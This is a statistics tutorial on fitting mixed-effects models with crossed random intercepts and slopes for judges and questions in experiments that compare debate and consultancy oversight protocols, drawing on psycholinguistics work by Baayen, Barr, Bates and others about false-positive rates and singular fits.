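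Müller and colleagues fitted one model with random intercepts for raters and transcripts, and another with random intercepts for transcripts alone. For ratings of how accurate the recommendations were, the crossed model attributed 30% of the variance to transcripts. The model without raters attributed none to transcripts, both for accuracy and for 16 of the 17 other qualities. They conclude that the strictness of some raters had hidden the differences between transcripts. This is doubtful, because when raters are assigned at random, leaving them out of the model should move roughly all of their variance into the variation within transcripts, and the share for transcripts should stay close to 30%. So many zeros look more like the result of a problem in fitting the simpler model.

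If the chain of shared judges and questions is broken, the software still returns an answer. Suppose one panel of five judges decides 40 questions, another panel decides 40 different ones, and the first panel scores higher. Its judges may be better or its questions easier, and the data can't distinguish the two. With standard deviations of 0.5 for judges and 1 for questions, the model would attribute twice as much of the gap to the judges as to the questions. This split comes entirely from the assumed normal distributions, under which the average of five judges varies more from panel to panel than the average of 40 questions. The protocol effect can still be separated from these differences if each panel works under both protocols. If one panel sees only debates and the other only consultancies, the protocol effect is confounded with differences in both judges and questions. A few questions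 that all judges decide would connect the panels.

### Shrinkage

If one judge gets nine of ten questions right and another gets 90 of 100, both score 90%, but the model's skill estimate is higher for the second judge. If the average accuracy is 80%, an average judge has a 38% chance of getting at least nine of ten right, so the first judge's score is weak evidence of above-average skill. An average judge has less than a 1% chance of getting at least 90 of 100 right.

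The model combines each judge's score with what it has estimated about judges in general. With $\sigma_J = 0.5$ and equally difficult questions, its estimate of $u_j$ solves

$$k_j - n_j p_j = \frac{u_j}{\sigma_J^2}$$

where $k_j$ is the number of correct judgments, $n_j$ the number of judgments and $p_j$ the accuracy implied by $u_j$. If the right-hand side were zero, $p_j$ would equal the judge's raw score. The term $u_j/\sigma_J^2$ pulls the estimate towards the average, and it matters less when $n_j$ is large. The solution is 83% for the judge with ten questions and 88% for the judge with 100. Statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage.

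Shrinkage also gives sensible estimates for judges with perfect scores, whose raw log-odds are infinite. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, two judges each got all 18 of their human debates right. If the average is 84% and the judges' standard deviation is again 0.5, the model would estimate each judge's accuracy at about 89%.

Baayen demonstrated the benefit of shrinkage with simulated reaction times from ten subjects whose true averages he knew. When he fitted a separate regression to each subject, a few subjects appeared extremely fast or slow. In a second simulated experiment with the same subjects, two of the extreme estimates moved back towards the average, and a third became extreme in the opposite direction. The shrunken estimates from a multilevel model were much closer to the true averages than those from the separate regressions.

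Shrinkage can mislead if the judges' intercepts are not normally distributed. For example, a judge may misunderstand the instructions and always pick the answer she finds less convincing. Her score then reflects that mistake rather than bad luck, but the model still pulls her estimate towards those of the other judges. Researchers should therefore look at raw scores as well.

### Stories, debaters and shared transcripts

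Oversight data often contain more groupings than judges and questions. If several questions come from one story, a confusing story makes all of them harder. Researchers can add a random intercept for stories, within which the questions are nested:

```r
correct ~ protocol + (1 | judge) + (1 | story/question)
```

With the slash, the software estimates one variance for stories and another for questions within a story. The slash also prevents an error when researchers number the questions from 1 within every story. In that case, `(1 | question)` alone would treat question 1 of every story as the same question.

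Stories matter most when each protocol uses different ones. In the earlier example, scores on the 20 questions had a standard deviation of 20 points, so their average had a standard deviation of 4.5 points. If the 20 questions come from only five stories and half the variance lies between stories, the standard deviation of the average rises to $\sqrt{200/5 + 200/20}$, or 7.1 points.

Human debaters are a third crossed factor, because each debater argues before several judges and about several questions. A single intercept per debater would be wrong, because a persuasive debater raises the judge's accuracy when she defends the correct answer and lowers it when she defends the wrong one. The model can add the skill of the debater on the correct side and subtract that of her opponent, which assumes that debaters are equally persuasive in both roles. It can instead give each debater a separate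 intercept for each role, but this takes more data to estimate. In consultancy only one role is filled, so the term for the other is zero. An experiment with one language model as the expert needs no debater terms.

When several judges read the same transcript, the model also needs a random intercept for transcripts. Suppose the running example had used one debate transcript and one consultancy transcript for each question, each read by five judges. A question's two transcripts can differ in quality, and that difference remains when researchers compare the protocols. If transcript quality changes accuracy by a standard deviation of 15 points, it alone would give the protocol effect a standard error of $\sqrt{2 \times 15^2/80}$, or 2.4 points, however many judges read each transcript.

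This design also cannot distinguish a question that is poorly suited to debate from one whose debate happened to go badly, because each question has only one debate. Telling them apart would require two or more transcripts under the same protocol for at least some questions.

### One judgment for each judge and question

A question may mislead one judge in particular, and in principle the model could include a term for each judge-question pair, `(1 | judge:question)`. But with only one judgment per pair, that term and the random variation in a single judgment both affect exactly one row, so the data cannot separate them.

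Baayen and colleagues use a constructed dataset, in which eight subjects each respond once to each of eight items, to show the problem. After allowing for subjects, items and the condition, the 42 remaining degrees of freedom are all taken up by the combination of subject and item, and none are left for noise. Baayen had earlier tried to estimate the standard deviations of both the combination and the noise from similar data with 12 subjects and 12 items, and the confidence intervals were huge.

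When each judge sees each question only once and outcomes are recorded as correct or incorrect, adding a random intercept for each judge-question pair mostly rescales the other coefficients. A model whose pair intercepts have a standard deviation of 1 and whose other coefficients are about a fifth larger predicts nearly the same accuracies as a model without pair intercepts, so the two are hard to distinguish from the data. Omitting the pair intercepts does little harm to the comparison of protocols, because each one affects a single row and makes no other row more predictable. When a language model judges the same question many times, the pair intercepts can be estimated, and they are needed because the repeated judgments are correlated.

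Some researchers have nested items within subjects, which means that an item's effect on one person need not resemble its effect on another. Baayen initially considered this less restrictive, but he and his colleagues later called it a strong assumption, because properties of words, such as length, affect everyone. The later view fits oversight experiments better, since a plausible wrong answer is likely to mislead most judges.

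### What the intercepts do to the protocol effect

In a balanced design such as the running example, judge skill and question difficulty cancel, so the difference in accuracy remains 10 points. Its standard error falls from 2.8 points to about 2.6 because the noise term no longer includes the differences among judges and questions.

In an unbalanced design, the intercepts also change the estimate. Suppose five judges are right 90% of the time and another five 70%, under either protocol. If the better judges each take 30 debates and ten consultancies, and the others do the reverse, accuracy is 85% in debate and 75% in consultancy. This difference is entirely due to who judged what. The random intercepts adjust for how accurate each judge is, but they remove only part of the false difference, because shrinkage makes the judges look more alike than they are. A separate coefficient for each judge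 would remove it completely, by comparing each judge only with herself.

The random-intercept model thus assumes that protocol assignment is unrelated to judges' skill and questions' difficulty. Random assignment leaves only accidental imbalances, such as those from missed sessions. Baayen and colleagues simulated experiments with 20 subjects and 40 items, no true effect and a random 20% of the responses missing. The mixed model gave false positives in 5.2% of these experiments, close to the intended 5%.

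A judge's intercept is also constant over the experiment, although judges may learn or tire. Researchers can add the session number as another fixed effect, and adding predictors can change the results substantially. Baayen and colleagues reanalysed a word recognition experiment in which seeing a word earlier seemed to slow people down when they saw it again. The effect reversed after Baayen and colleagues added several predictors, including the response time on the preceding trial, and removed outliers. Researchers should therefore decide which predictors to include before they see the results.

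The model's most consequential assumption is that debate changes the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount for every judge and question, since $\beta_1$ has no subscript for either. The gain in percentage points can still vary, but only because it depends on the starting accuracy. An increase of 0.76 in the log-odds adds 18 points to an accuracy of 50% and fewer than three to one of 95%. If only two of ten judges gained from debate, the model would still fit one effect for all ten, and its standard error would be calculated as if any new judge would gain just as much. Adding random slopes for judges and questions removes this assumption.

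## Random slopes: when a protocol helps some judges and questions more than others

Suppose again that two of the ten judges in the running example account for debate's whole gain. The protocol effect is then zero for eight judges and 50 points for the other two. These ten effects have a standard deviation of 21 points, so the standard error of their average is $21/\sqrt{10}$, or 6.7 points, far more than the 2.6 points from the random-intercept model. Random slopes include this variation between judges in the model.

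### A protocol effect for each judge and each question

A random slope is the amount by which the protocol effect for one judge or question departs from the average effect. With slopes for both, the logistic model becomes

$$\log\frac{p_{jq}}{1-p_{jq}} = \beta_0 + u_j + w_q + (\beta_1 + a_j + b_q)\,C_{jq}$$

As before, $u_j$ and $w_q$ are the intercepts for judge $j$ and question $q$. The new terms, $a_j$ and $b_q$, are the slopes. If $a_j$ is positive, debate helps judge $j$ more than it helps the average judge. If $b_q$ is negative, debate helps less on question $q$ than on the average question. Both sets of slopes have mean zero, with standard deviation $\tau_J$ for judges and $\tau_Q$ for questions.

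The protocol code $C_{jq}$ is now ½ for debate and −½ for consultancy, instead of 1 and 0. The difference between the two is still 1, so $\beta_1$ is still the average protocol effect. Judd and colleagues point out that with codes of 1 and 0, the intercept variance describes only the condition coded 0, which here would be consultancy. With the new codes, the judge intercept $u_j$ describes a judge's skill averaged over both protocols.

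Each judge now has two random effects, and these may be correlated. Debate might help weak judges most, for example, because strong judges already ask consultants the right questions. In that case $a_j$ would tend to be negative where $u_j$ is positive. The model estimates one such correlation for judges and another for questions. Together with the four standard deviations, that makes six parameters for the random effects. In R, the code is

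```r
d$debate <- ifelse(d$protocol == "Debate", 0.5, -0.5)
glmer(correct ~ debate + (1 + debate | judge) + (1 + debate | question),
      family = binomial, data = d)
```

The term `(1 + debate | judge)` lets both the intercept and the protocol effect vary from judge to judge.

The same increase in log-odds adds fewer percentage points where accuracy is already high, so finding no slope variance in a logistic model doesn't show that debate adds the same number of percentage points on every question.

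### Why more questions can't make up for too few judges

What slopes do to the standard error is easiest to work out on the probability scale, where a correct judgment counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. The corresponding model is

$$Y_{jq} = \beta_0 + u_j + w_q + (\beta_1 + a_j + b_q)\,C_{jq} + e_{jq}$$

where $e_{jq}$ is the noise in a single judgment, with variance $\sigma_e^2$. The estimated protocol effect $D$ is the average of $Y$ over the debate judgments minus its average over the consultancy judgments. With $J$ judges who each decide all $Q$ questions, half under each protocol, each part of the model contributes to $D$ as follows:

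1. The intercepts cancel, because every judge and every question appears equally often under both protocols.
2. A judge's slope raises her accuracy by $a_j/2$ in debate and lowers it by $a_j/2$ in consultancy, which changes the gap between the two by $a_j$. Since she makes a share $1/J$ of the judgments under each protocol, $D$ changes by $a_j/J$. Over all $J$ judges, these contributions have a variance of $\tau_J^2/J$.
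3. By the same reasoning, the question slopes contribute $\tau_Q^2/Q$.
4. The noise in each protocol's average has a variance of $\sigma_e^2$ divided by $JQ/2$ judgments. The variances for the two protocols add up to $4\sigma_e^2/(JQ)$.

The variance of the estimated protocol effect is therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = \frac{\tau_J^2}{J} + \frac{\tau_Q^2}{Q} + \frac{4\sigma_e^2}{JQ}$$

Judd and colleagues give an equivalent formula for counterbalanced designs. They code the two conditions as 1 and −1, so their slope variances are a quarter of the ones here.

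The first term, $\tau_J^2/J$, does not depend on the number of questions. Adding questions shrinks the other two terms towards zero, but the variance never falls below the first. Extra questions only give a better estimate of how much debate helps these particular judges.

### Four intervals around the same 10-point effect

Suppose the standard deviations in the running example are 6 percentage points for the judge intercepts, 15 for the question intercepts, 10 for the judge slopes and 20 for the question slopes, and that the residual variance $\sigma_e^2$ is 0.12. These values are invented but consistent with the example. If the slopes are normally distributed, about two thirds of judges would have a protocol effect between 0 and 20 points. Debate would lower accuracy for about one judge in six and on about three questions in ten.

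The formula then gives $0.10^2/10 = 0.0010$ for the judge slopes, $0.20^2/80 = 0.0005$ for the question slopes and $4 \times 0.12/800 = 0.0006$ for the noise. The sum is 0.0021, and its square root gives a standard error of 4.6 points. The judge slopes have only half the standard deviation of the question slopes, but they account for almost half of the variance because there are only ten judges.

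A model that omits a slope treats the variation it causes as noise. Since each slope enters with a factor of ½ or −½, it adds a quarter of its variance to the residual, 0.0025 for the judges and 0.01 for the questions. The four analyses of the same 800 judgments then compare as follows:

| Analysis | Variance of the estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial | 4 × 0.1575/800 | 2.8 points | 4.5 to 15.5 points |
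| Random intercepts only | 4 × 0.1325/800 | 2.6 points | 5.0 to 15.0 points |
| Judge slopes added | 0.0010 + 4 × 0.13/800 | 4.1 points | 2.0 to 18.0 points |
| Both slopes | 0.0010 + 0.0005 + 4 × 0.12/800 | 4.6 points | 1.0 to 19.0 points |

All four intervals extend 1.96 standard errors to either side. With only ten judges, an interval based on the t distribution would be wider.

The binomial formula uses the whole variance of single judgments, which averages 0.1575 over the two protocols. Random intercepts remove the part due to skill and difficulty, which cancel in a balanced comparison, so the interval becomes narrower. Neither analysis accounts for the slopes, which don't cancel. Researchers can therefore add random intercepts for judges and questions, report that they have accounted for both, and end up with an interval further from the correct one than the binomial interval was.

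The error grows with the number of questions. If the ten judges decided 800 questions instead of 80, the random-intercept model would give an interval from 8.4 to 11.6 points, and the model with both slopes would give one from 3.5 to 16.5. If 100 judges decided the original 80 questions, also for a total of 8,000 judgments, the model with both slopes would give an interval from 5.0 to 15.0 points.

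Researchers can also gain precision by spreading the same number of judgments over more judges. If 40 judges each decided 20 of the 80 questions, ten under each protocol, there would still be 800 judgments. The noise and question terms would stay the same, but the judge term would fall from 0.0010 to 0.00025, and the interval would narrow, running from 2.8 to 17.2 points. Training 40 judges costs more than training ten, however. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues, 2026) spread 1,600 ratings of AI-written case descriptions across 100 mental-health practitioners. With 100 judges and the standard deviations of the running example, judge slopes would add only 0.0001 to the variance.

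The judge term also limits the chance of detecting an effect. With ten judges and unlimited questions, the standard error would be 3.2 points. If the true protocol effect were 5 points, the experiment would find a significant difference only about 35% of the time. Judd and colleagues describe how this also happens in experiments with few stimuli, where adding participants raises the chance of detecting an effect only up to a limit set by the stimuli.

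### Eight systems and three raters

In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) found a judge term large enough to overturn their benchmark's conclusions. They had eight language models summarize sentences in one to five emojis, and three fluent Bangla speakers rated how well the emojis captured each sentence's emotion. Every rater scored all eight models on the same 290 sentences from 1 to 5, which gave 6,960 ratings. The models correspond to protocols in an oversight experiment, the sentences to questions and the raters to judges. The outcome is a rating rather than a correct or incorrect judgment, but its variance divides up in the same way.

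Their analysis of variance tests the differences between systems against two kinds of variation. The result is $F(7, 4046) = 18.62$ (p < $10^{-16}$) against the residual, and $F(7, 14) = 0.59$ (p = 0.76) against the interaction between system and rater. The results differ only because the denominator is 0.64 in the first test and 20.25 in the second. The interaction measures how far each rater's comparison of the systems departs from the panel's, so it corresponds to the judge slopes and is the right denominator for a claim about raters in general. It has only 14 degrees of freedom because there were only three raters, and more sentences would not increase that number.

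The raters' average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. These differences in generosity correspond to random intercepts and cancel when each rater scores every system, but differences in taste do not. One rater gave a third of a point more for each additional emoji, another gave less than a tenth of a point more, and the third showed no clear preference. Since the systems averaged between 2.6 and 5 emojis per sentence, a system that used many did well with the rater who favored them most and had little advantage with the other two.

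Sadab and Sakhawat also compared the systems in pairs. Of the 28 differences, 19 were significant when they averaged over the raters and tested across sentences, but none were when they treated the rater as the unit of replication. This doesn't show that the systems are equally good, because a test with three raters would miss all but very large differences. They also claim in their abstract that removing any one rater changes the winning system, but in their results this happens for only two of the three.

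They estimate that 27 raters would give a reliable ranking with the existing sentences, but that no number of sentences would be enough with three raters. The claim about sentences follows from the same reasoning as the judge term in the variance formula. The estimate of 27 is probably too optimistic, because the systems differed less than rater disagreement would produce by chance, which makes the usual estimate of the true variance among systems zero. If the systems really are equally good, no number of raters can produce a reliable ranking.

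### Which slopes a design can estimate

Researchers can estimate a judge's slope only if she works under both protocols. If she works only under debate, her accuracy combines her general skill with any advantage debate gives her, and researchers can't separate the two. The same holds for a question that appears under only one protocol. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, call a model with such a slope unidentifiable, because infinitely many parameter values fit the data equally well.

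Judd and colleagues list the variance components that each design can separate. The table applies their scheme to judges and questions, and adds the interval that each design would give with ten judges, 80 questions and the standard deviations assumed above:

| Judges work under | Questions appear under | Judge slopes | Question slopes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both protocols | Both protocols | Estimable | Estimable | 1.0 to 19.0 points |
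| Both protocols | One protocol | Estimable | Mixed with difficulty | −1.1 to 21.1 points |
| One protocol | Both protocols | Mixed with skill | Estimable | −1.7 to 21.7 points |
| One protocol | One protocol | Mixed with skill | Mixed with difficulty | −4.2 to 24.2 points |

The last design has only 400 judgments, because each judge decides only the 40 questions assigned to her protocol.

Even when the data cannot separate the judges' slopes from their intercepts, variation in the slopes still adds uncertainty to the estimated protocol effect, and the random intercepts account for it. Suppose each protocol has its own five judges. The variance of accuracy among judges with the same protocol is $\sigma_J^2 + \tau_J^2/4$, where $\sigma_J$ is the standard deviation of the intercepts, and the random intercept absorbs all of it. This variance no longer cancels when the protocols are compared,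 because different judges supply the two averages, so it goes into the standard error of the protocol effect. A model with only random intercepts for judges is therefore correct for this design, but it is wrong for the running example, where judges work under both protocols.

Each judge also has to make more than one judgment under each protocol, because otherwise slope variance cannot be told apart from random error (Barr, 2013, *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*). If a judge decides one question by debate and another by consultancy, the difference between the two results reflects both her slope and the random error in each judgment. When each person makes only one judgment, as in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, even the judge's intercept cannot be separated from random error.

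### Is leaving out the slopes the cautious choice?

A model without slopes has fewer parameters and makes fewer demands on the data, so it can look like the more conservative choice. In statistics, however, a conservative method is one that rarely reports an effect where none exists, and by that standard the claim is wrong for a balanced design. Adding judge slopes takes $\tau_J^2/4$ out of the residual and puts $\tau_J^2/J$ into the variance of the estimate. The net change is

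$$\frac{\tau_J^2}{J}\left(1 - \frac{1}{Q}\right)$$

which is never negative. The formula for questions is the same with $J$ and $Q$ exchanged. When the slopes vary, leaving them out makes the interval too narrow, and when they don't, it changes nothing except for errors in estimating the variances.

Suppose debate and consultancy are equally good on average in the running example, but judges and questions differ in how much debate helps them. Under the random-intercept model, a measured difference is significant if it exceeds 5.0 points. The true standard error is 4.6 points, so false positives occur about 27% of the time instead of 5%. With 800 questions and the same ten judges, they would occur about 63% of the time.

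Barr and colleagues measured this error in a large simulation. Each simulated experiment had 24 subjects and 12 or 24 items, with one response from each subject to each item. In one version, half the subjects saw an item in one condition and the other half saw it in the other, as in the running example. The researchers drew the variances of the intercepts, slopes and noise at random between 0 and 3 and generated 100,000 datasets for each combination of settings. The false-positive rates at the 5% level, and the chances of detecting a true effect of 0.8, were as follows:

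| Analysis | False positives, 12 items | False positives, 24 items | Detection, 12 items | Detection, 24 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random intercepts only | 44.0% | 49.8% | 85.3% | 93.5% |
| By-subject test, F1 | 17.6% | 13.9% | 64.0% | 72.4% |
| Both slopes, with correlations | 5.9% | 5.6% | 46.0% | 61.0% |
| min F′ | 2.7% | 3.1% | 32.7% | 51.2% |

The random-intercept model was worse than F1, a test that ignores the items. It detected more true effects, but only because it gave significant results far too often, whether or not there was an effect. When Barr and colleagues tightened its threshold until it gave 5% false positives, it detected 53.1% of true effects with 24 items, while the full model, which has both slopes, detected 59.1% after the same correction. The full model also detected considerably more than min F′.

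In the simulation, the slope variances for subjects and for items each equaled the noise variance on average, while in the running example they are a twelfth and a third of it. With every variance at 1.5, the middle of its range, the variance formula predicts false-positive rates of 45% and 51% for the random-intercept model, close to the simulated rates. The 27% calculated for the running example is therefore lower mainly because its slope variances are smaller.

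In the version where each item appeared in only one condition, the random-intercept model gave false positives in 10% to 11% of experiments. Here the item intercepts accounted for most of the variation the model needed to capture, and only the subject slopes were missing.

### The dispute over maximal models

Barr and colleagues concluded that researchers who test a hypothesis chosen in advance should fit the maximal model, which includes every random intercept and slope that the design can support and the correlations between them. They noted that the older by-subject analysis of variance had always tested an effect against its variation across subjects, but many users of the new mixed models had dropped that safeguard without noticing. In 150 articles from the *Journal of Memory and Language*, they found 20 that used mixed models. Six of these had only random intercepts, with no justification,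 and another six did not describe their random effects.

Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, objected that maximal models are often too complex for the data. A grouping with $k$ conditions needs $k(k+1)/2$ variances and covariances. Three factors with two levels each give eight conditions, so the model needs 36 parameters for subjects and 36 for items. Bates and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with this design, 56 subjects and 32 items, which Barr and colleagues had used as an illustration. The maximal model's estimates looked reasonable, but the data supported far fewer dimensions of variation than the model contained. The simplified model kept only the two intercepts and one item slope out of 16 variance components. Both models led to the same conclusions about the fixed effects.

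They also criticized the simulations by Barr and colleagues for using an unusually large effect and correlations of up to 0.8 between intercepts and slopes. The size of the effect doesn't affect the false-positive rates, which come from datasets with no average effect. The correlations don't explain those rates either, since models with both slopes but no correlations did about as well as the maximal model, with 5.9% and 5.6% false positives. Bates and colleagues agree that omitting a variance component that is present may produce too many significant results. They disagree with Barr and colleagues about whether to keep a component that the data don't clearly support.

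Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, measured how much power is lost by including unneeded random slopes. They simulated reaction times for 50 subjects who each responded to 20 items under both conditions, with a true effect of 25 milliseconds and noise with a standard deviation of 300. In the case least favourable to the maximal model, where the effect was the same for every subject and item, that model detected the effect in 36.4% of 10,000 simulated experiments, and the random-intercept model detected it in 45.5%. The false-positive rate was 3.0% for the maximal model and 5.1% for the random-intercept model.

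Most of this loss arises because an estimated variance cannot be negative. When the true slope variance is zero, chance makes some estimates positive and no negative estimates offset them, so the standard error is too large on average. Including the slopes is therefore more conservative even when they are truly absent, because the maximal model's false-positive rate falls below the correct rate that the random-intercept model has in that case.

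Matuschek and colleagues also varied the size of the slopes and selected the model from the data. Starting from the maximal model, they removed one component at a time until a further removal made the fit significantly worse at the 0.2 level, a lenient threshold that makes slopes harder to discard. When the standard deviations of the slopes were below about 40 milliseconds, this procedure detected more true effects than the maximal model, with a false-positive rate only slightly above 5%. With 30 subjects and 10 items, the advantage held over a wider range of standard deviations.

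Even small slopes can considerably raise the false-positive rate if researchers omit them in every analysis. When the slopes have standard deviations of 40 milliseconds, the variance formula adapted to this design implies that a random-intercept model would give false positives about 12% of the time. The procedure avoids most of these errors because it tends to keep the slopes in the datasets where they show up.

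Researchers still follow both approaches. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension* calls the "maximal" and "data-driven" approaches the two predominant philosophies in psycholinguistics. Many studies combine them. In *ManyBabies 3*, a study of infant learning across many laboratories, the researchers began with a maximal structure for subjects and removed the theoretically less important terms until the model converged.

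Much of the objection to maximal models does not apply to a comparison of two protocols, which needs only three variance and covariance parameters for judges and three for questions, instead of 36 each. Frossard and Renaud consider the maximal structure unsuitable for experiments with two or more factors but possibly usable with one, although they warn that it often fails to converge even in small models. If the software cannot fit the full model, researchers can usually drop the two correlations, which are the least important parameters, and keep both slopes with little effect on the false-positive rate.

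Testing whether to keep the judge slopes is less reliable in an oversight experiment than in the simulations by Matuschek and colleagues, which had at least 30 subjects. In the running example, each judge's own protocol effect has a standard error of about 8 points from the noise alone. A standard F test at the 5% level would miss judge slopes with a standard deviation of 10 points about 30% of the time, and raising the threshold to 0.2 would only reduce that to about 13%. Researchers who dropped the slopes after such a test would remove the largest term in the variance of the protocol effect. Keeping an unneeded slope loses some power, but that is easier to accept than a false-positive rate of 27%. When judges and questions both appear under both protocols, researchers should therefore decide to include both slopes before they see the results.

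## Fitting the model when there are few judges

A model with slopes for judges and questions has to estimate how much the protocol effect varies from judge to judge, and the running example has only ten judges. With so few, fitting the model often produces a warning or a variance estimate of zero, and how researchers respond can considerably change the interval on the protocol effect.

### How the software fits the model

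Maximum likelihood chooses the coefficients and variances that make the observed judgments as probable as possible. That probability depends on the random effects of every judge and question, which nobody observes, so the software averages over all the values they could take:

$$L(\beta,\Sigma)=\int\left[\prod_{i=1}^{800}P(y_i\mid\beta,b)\right]f(b\mid\Sigma)\,db$$

Here $y_i$ is the outcome of judgment $i$, $b$ is the list of all random effects, $f$ is their normal distribution, and $\Sigma$ contains its variances and correlations. With an intercept and a slope for each of 10 judges and each of 80 questions, $b$ has 180 entries, so the integral has 180 dimensions.

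If only the judges had random effects, the integral would split into ten two-dimensional integrals, because each judge's results would depend only on her own two effects. A computer can calculate such small integrals accurately by summing values on a grid. Crossing prevents this split because all ten judges' results on question 1 depend on that question's effects, and the same judges also decide question 2, so every judgment is linked to every other. Holding the judges' effects constant would separate the questions, but an integral over the 20 judge effects would remain. A grid with ten points in each of those dimensions would have $10^{20}$ points.

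The software therefore approximates the integral. According to *Scalable Krylov Subspace Methods for Generalized Mixed-Effects Models with Crossed Random Effects* (2025), lme4 and the similar package glmmTMB both use the Laplace approximation, which works as follows:

1. For trial values of the coefficients and variances, the software finds the random effects at which the expression inside the integral is largest.
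2. It measures how sharply the logarithm of the expression curves at that peak.
3. It replaces the expression with a normal curve that has the same height and curvature at the peak. The volume under a normal curve has a simple formula.
4. An optimizer, the part of the software that searches for the maximum, changes the trial values and repeats the first three steps until it finds no further improvement.

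The result is exact for normally distributed outcomes such as log reaction times, because the expression already has the shape of a normal curve, but not for correct-or-incorrect judgments. *Fitting Linear Mixed-Effects Models using lme4* (2014), a reference paper for the software, covers only the exact case and leaves logistic models to a future paper. Researchers who cite it for a logistic model should therefore add that they used the Laplace approximation.

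### Where the approximation is poor

The approximation is good when each judge and question has many judgments, with a fair number of both right and wrong answers. If a judge gets all five of her questions right, the data make low skill unlikely but barely limit how high her skill might be. The true curve then falls more slowly on the high-skill side of its peak than on the low-skill side, so the symmetric normal curve fits it poorly.

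High accuracy makes this worse, because nearly all the information about a judge comes from her few errors. A judge who is right 95% of the time makes only about two errors in 40 debates. There is even less data on each question, which gets ten judgments in the running example. If every judge has an 88% chance of being right, all ten judgments will be right 28% of the time.

Collecting more data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Improved Laplace Approximation for Marginal Likelihoods* (2015) notes that with crossed random effects the standard approximation is not asymptotically valid, meaning that its error need not vanish as the experiment grows. Each new judge or question also adds dimensions to the integral. The more accurate grid method in lme4 can't be used here because it works only for models with a single random intercept. Researchers can check the approximation by simulating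 data from their fitted model, refitting the model to those data, and comparing the new estimates with the values used in the simulation.

### A failed search, a singular fit and an unidentifiable slope

Researchers often describe three different problems by saying that the model "didn't converge", but only the first is a failure of convergence.

In the first case, the optimizer stops before it has clearly reached a maximum, and lme4 warns that the model failed to converge. The estimates may be wrong, or they may be fine and the check too strict. The warning is about the optimizer's search and is not evidence about the judges.

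A singular fit, by contrast, usually occurs when the search for the best estimates has succeeded. A test file from the R Project (2026) adds a second grouping to reaction times from 18 people, with only two groups, one of 170 rows and one of ten. R estimates the grouping's variance as zero, which is the boundary because a variance can't be negative, and prints `boundary (singular) fit: see help('isSingular')`.

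A correlation of 1 or −1 is another form of the same problem. RePsychLing's course notes *Convergence, singularity and all that* explain that the random effects then no longer spread out in every direction. For judges with an intercept and a slope, all ten judges' points would lie on one line, so knowing a judge's skill would tell us exactly how much debate helps her, which is implausible for real people. The problem is easy to see when comparing two protocols, but models with three or more random effects per group can be singular even when every variance is well above zero and no correlation is close to ±1, according to *isSingular*, the help page the message refers to.

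The third problem is the unidentifiable slope, which arises when researchers include judge slopes even though each judge works under only one protocol. If judges' log-odds have a variance of 0.29 under both protocols, a model with an intercept standard deviation of 0.54 and no slopes fits exactly as well as one with standard deviations of 0.2 for the intercepts and 1 for the slopes. R may print one of these answers without warning. Neither more data of the same kind nor a better optimizer would help. Researchers can detect this problem before fitting a model by counting how many judgments each judge makes under each protocol.

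### What five judges reveal about a standard deviation

Few judges make singular fits common because a small sample says little about spread. If researchers could observe $J$ normally distributed judge effects directly and calculated their standard deviation $s$, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation would run from

$$s\sqrt{\frac{J-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}}\quad\text{to}\quad s\sqrt{\frac{J-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

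where the two $\chi^2$ values are percentiles of the chi-square distribution with $J-1$ degrees of freedom. For different numbers of judges this gives:

| Judges | Lower limit | Upper limit | Interval if the estimate is 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 × estimate | 2.87 × estimate | 6.0 to 28.7 points |
| 10 | 0.69 × estimate | 1.83 × estimate | 6.9 to 18.3 points |
| 20 | 0.76 × estimate | 1.46 × estimate | 7.6 to 14.6 points |

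With five judges, the same estimate could come from a protocol that helps almost every judge or from one that harms more than a third of them.

Real data are less informative than this, because researchers see each judge's protocol effect only through her right and wrong answers. Suppose the running example had five judges instead of ten, each still deciding 40 questions under each protocol. With the residual variance of 0.12 assumed earlier, the noise in one judge's measured effect has a standard deviation of 7.7 points. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 10 points, the measured effects will have one of about 12.6 points, and the software must then estimate how much of that variation is noise.

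The five measured effects will sometimes, by chance, be no more spread out than noise alone would make them. The best-fitting slope variance is then zero. In a simplified calculation that treats the noise as known and normal, this happens about 24% of the time with five judges, 7% with ten and 1% with 20.

### Why a variance of zero doesn't show that judges are alike

If debate helped all five judges equally, the same calculation would give an estimate of zero about 71% of the time. A zero is therefore only about three times as likely when the judges are alike as when their effects have a standard deviation of 10 points. This is weak evidence that the judges are alike, and before the experiment most people would have expected them to differ at least a little.

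Andrew Gelman (2011) made the same point about multilevel models in general. When software estimates a variance as zero or a correlation as ±1, the usual reason is that the data contain little information about that parameter. He did not want to claim that the unexplained variation is exactly zero.

The confidence interval is nevertheless calculated as if the claim were true. With five judges, the variance formula gives

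$$\frac{0.10^2}{5}+\frac{0.20^2}{80}+\frac{4\times0.12}{400}=0.0037$$

for a standard error of 6.1 points. Around a 10-point protocol effect, the 95% interval runs from −1.9 to 21.9 points. If the software sets the judge slopes to zero, the first term disappears, the standard error falls to 4.1 points and the interval runs from 1.9 to 18.1. The effect has become significant because the experiment had too few judges to measure how much they differ.

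Researchers would get the same narrower interval for a claim about these five judges alone, since both calculations leave out the variation among judges. A singular fit can thus turn the judges into a fixed effect without the researchers choosing to, and they may still report the result as if it applied to new judges.

### Simulations with few groups

Political scientists have studied this problem because they often compare countries and seldom have more than a couple of dozen to compare. Stegmueller (2013), in *How Many Countries for Multilevel Modeling?*, compared maximum likelihood with Bayesian methods on simulated data. He concluded that with fewer than about 20 countries, maximum likelihood gives biased estimates of the effects of country characteristics, and its confidence intervals are much too narrow.

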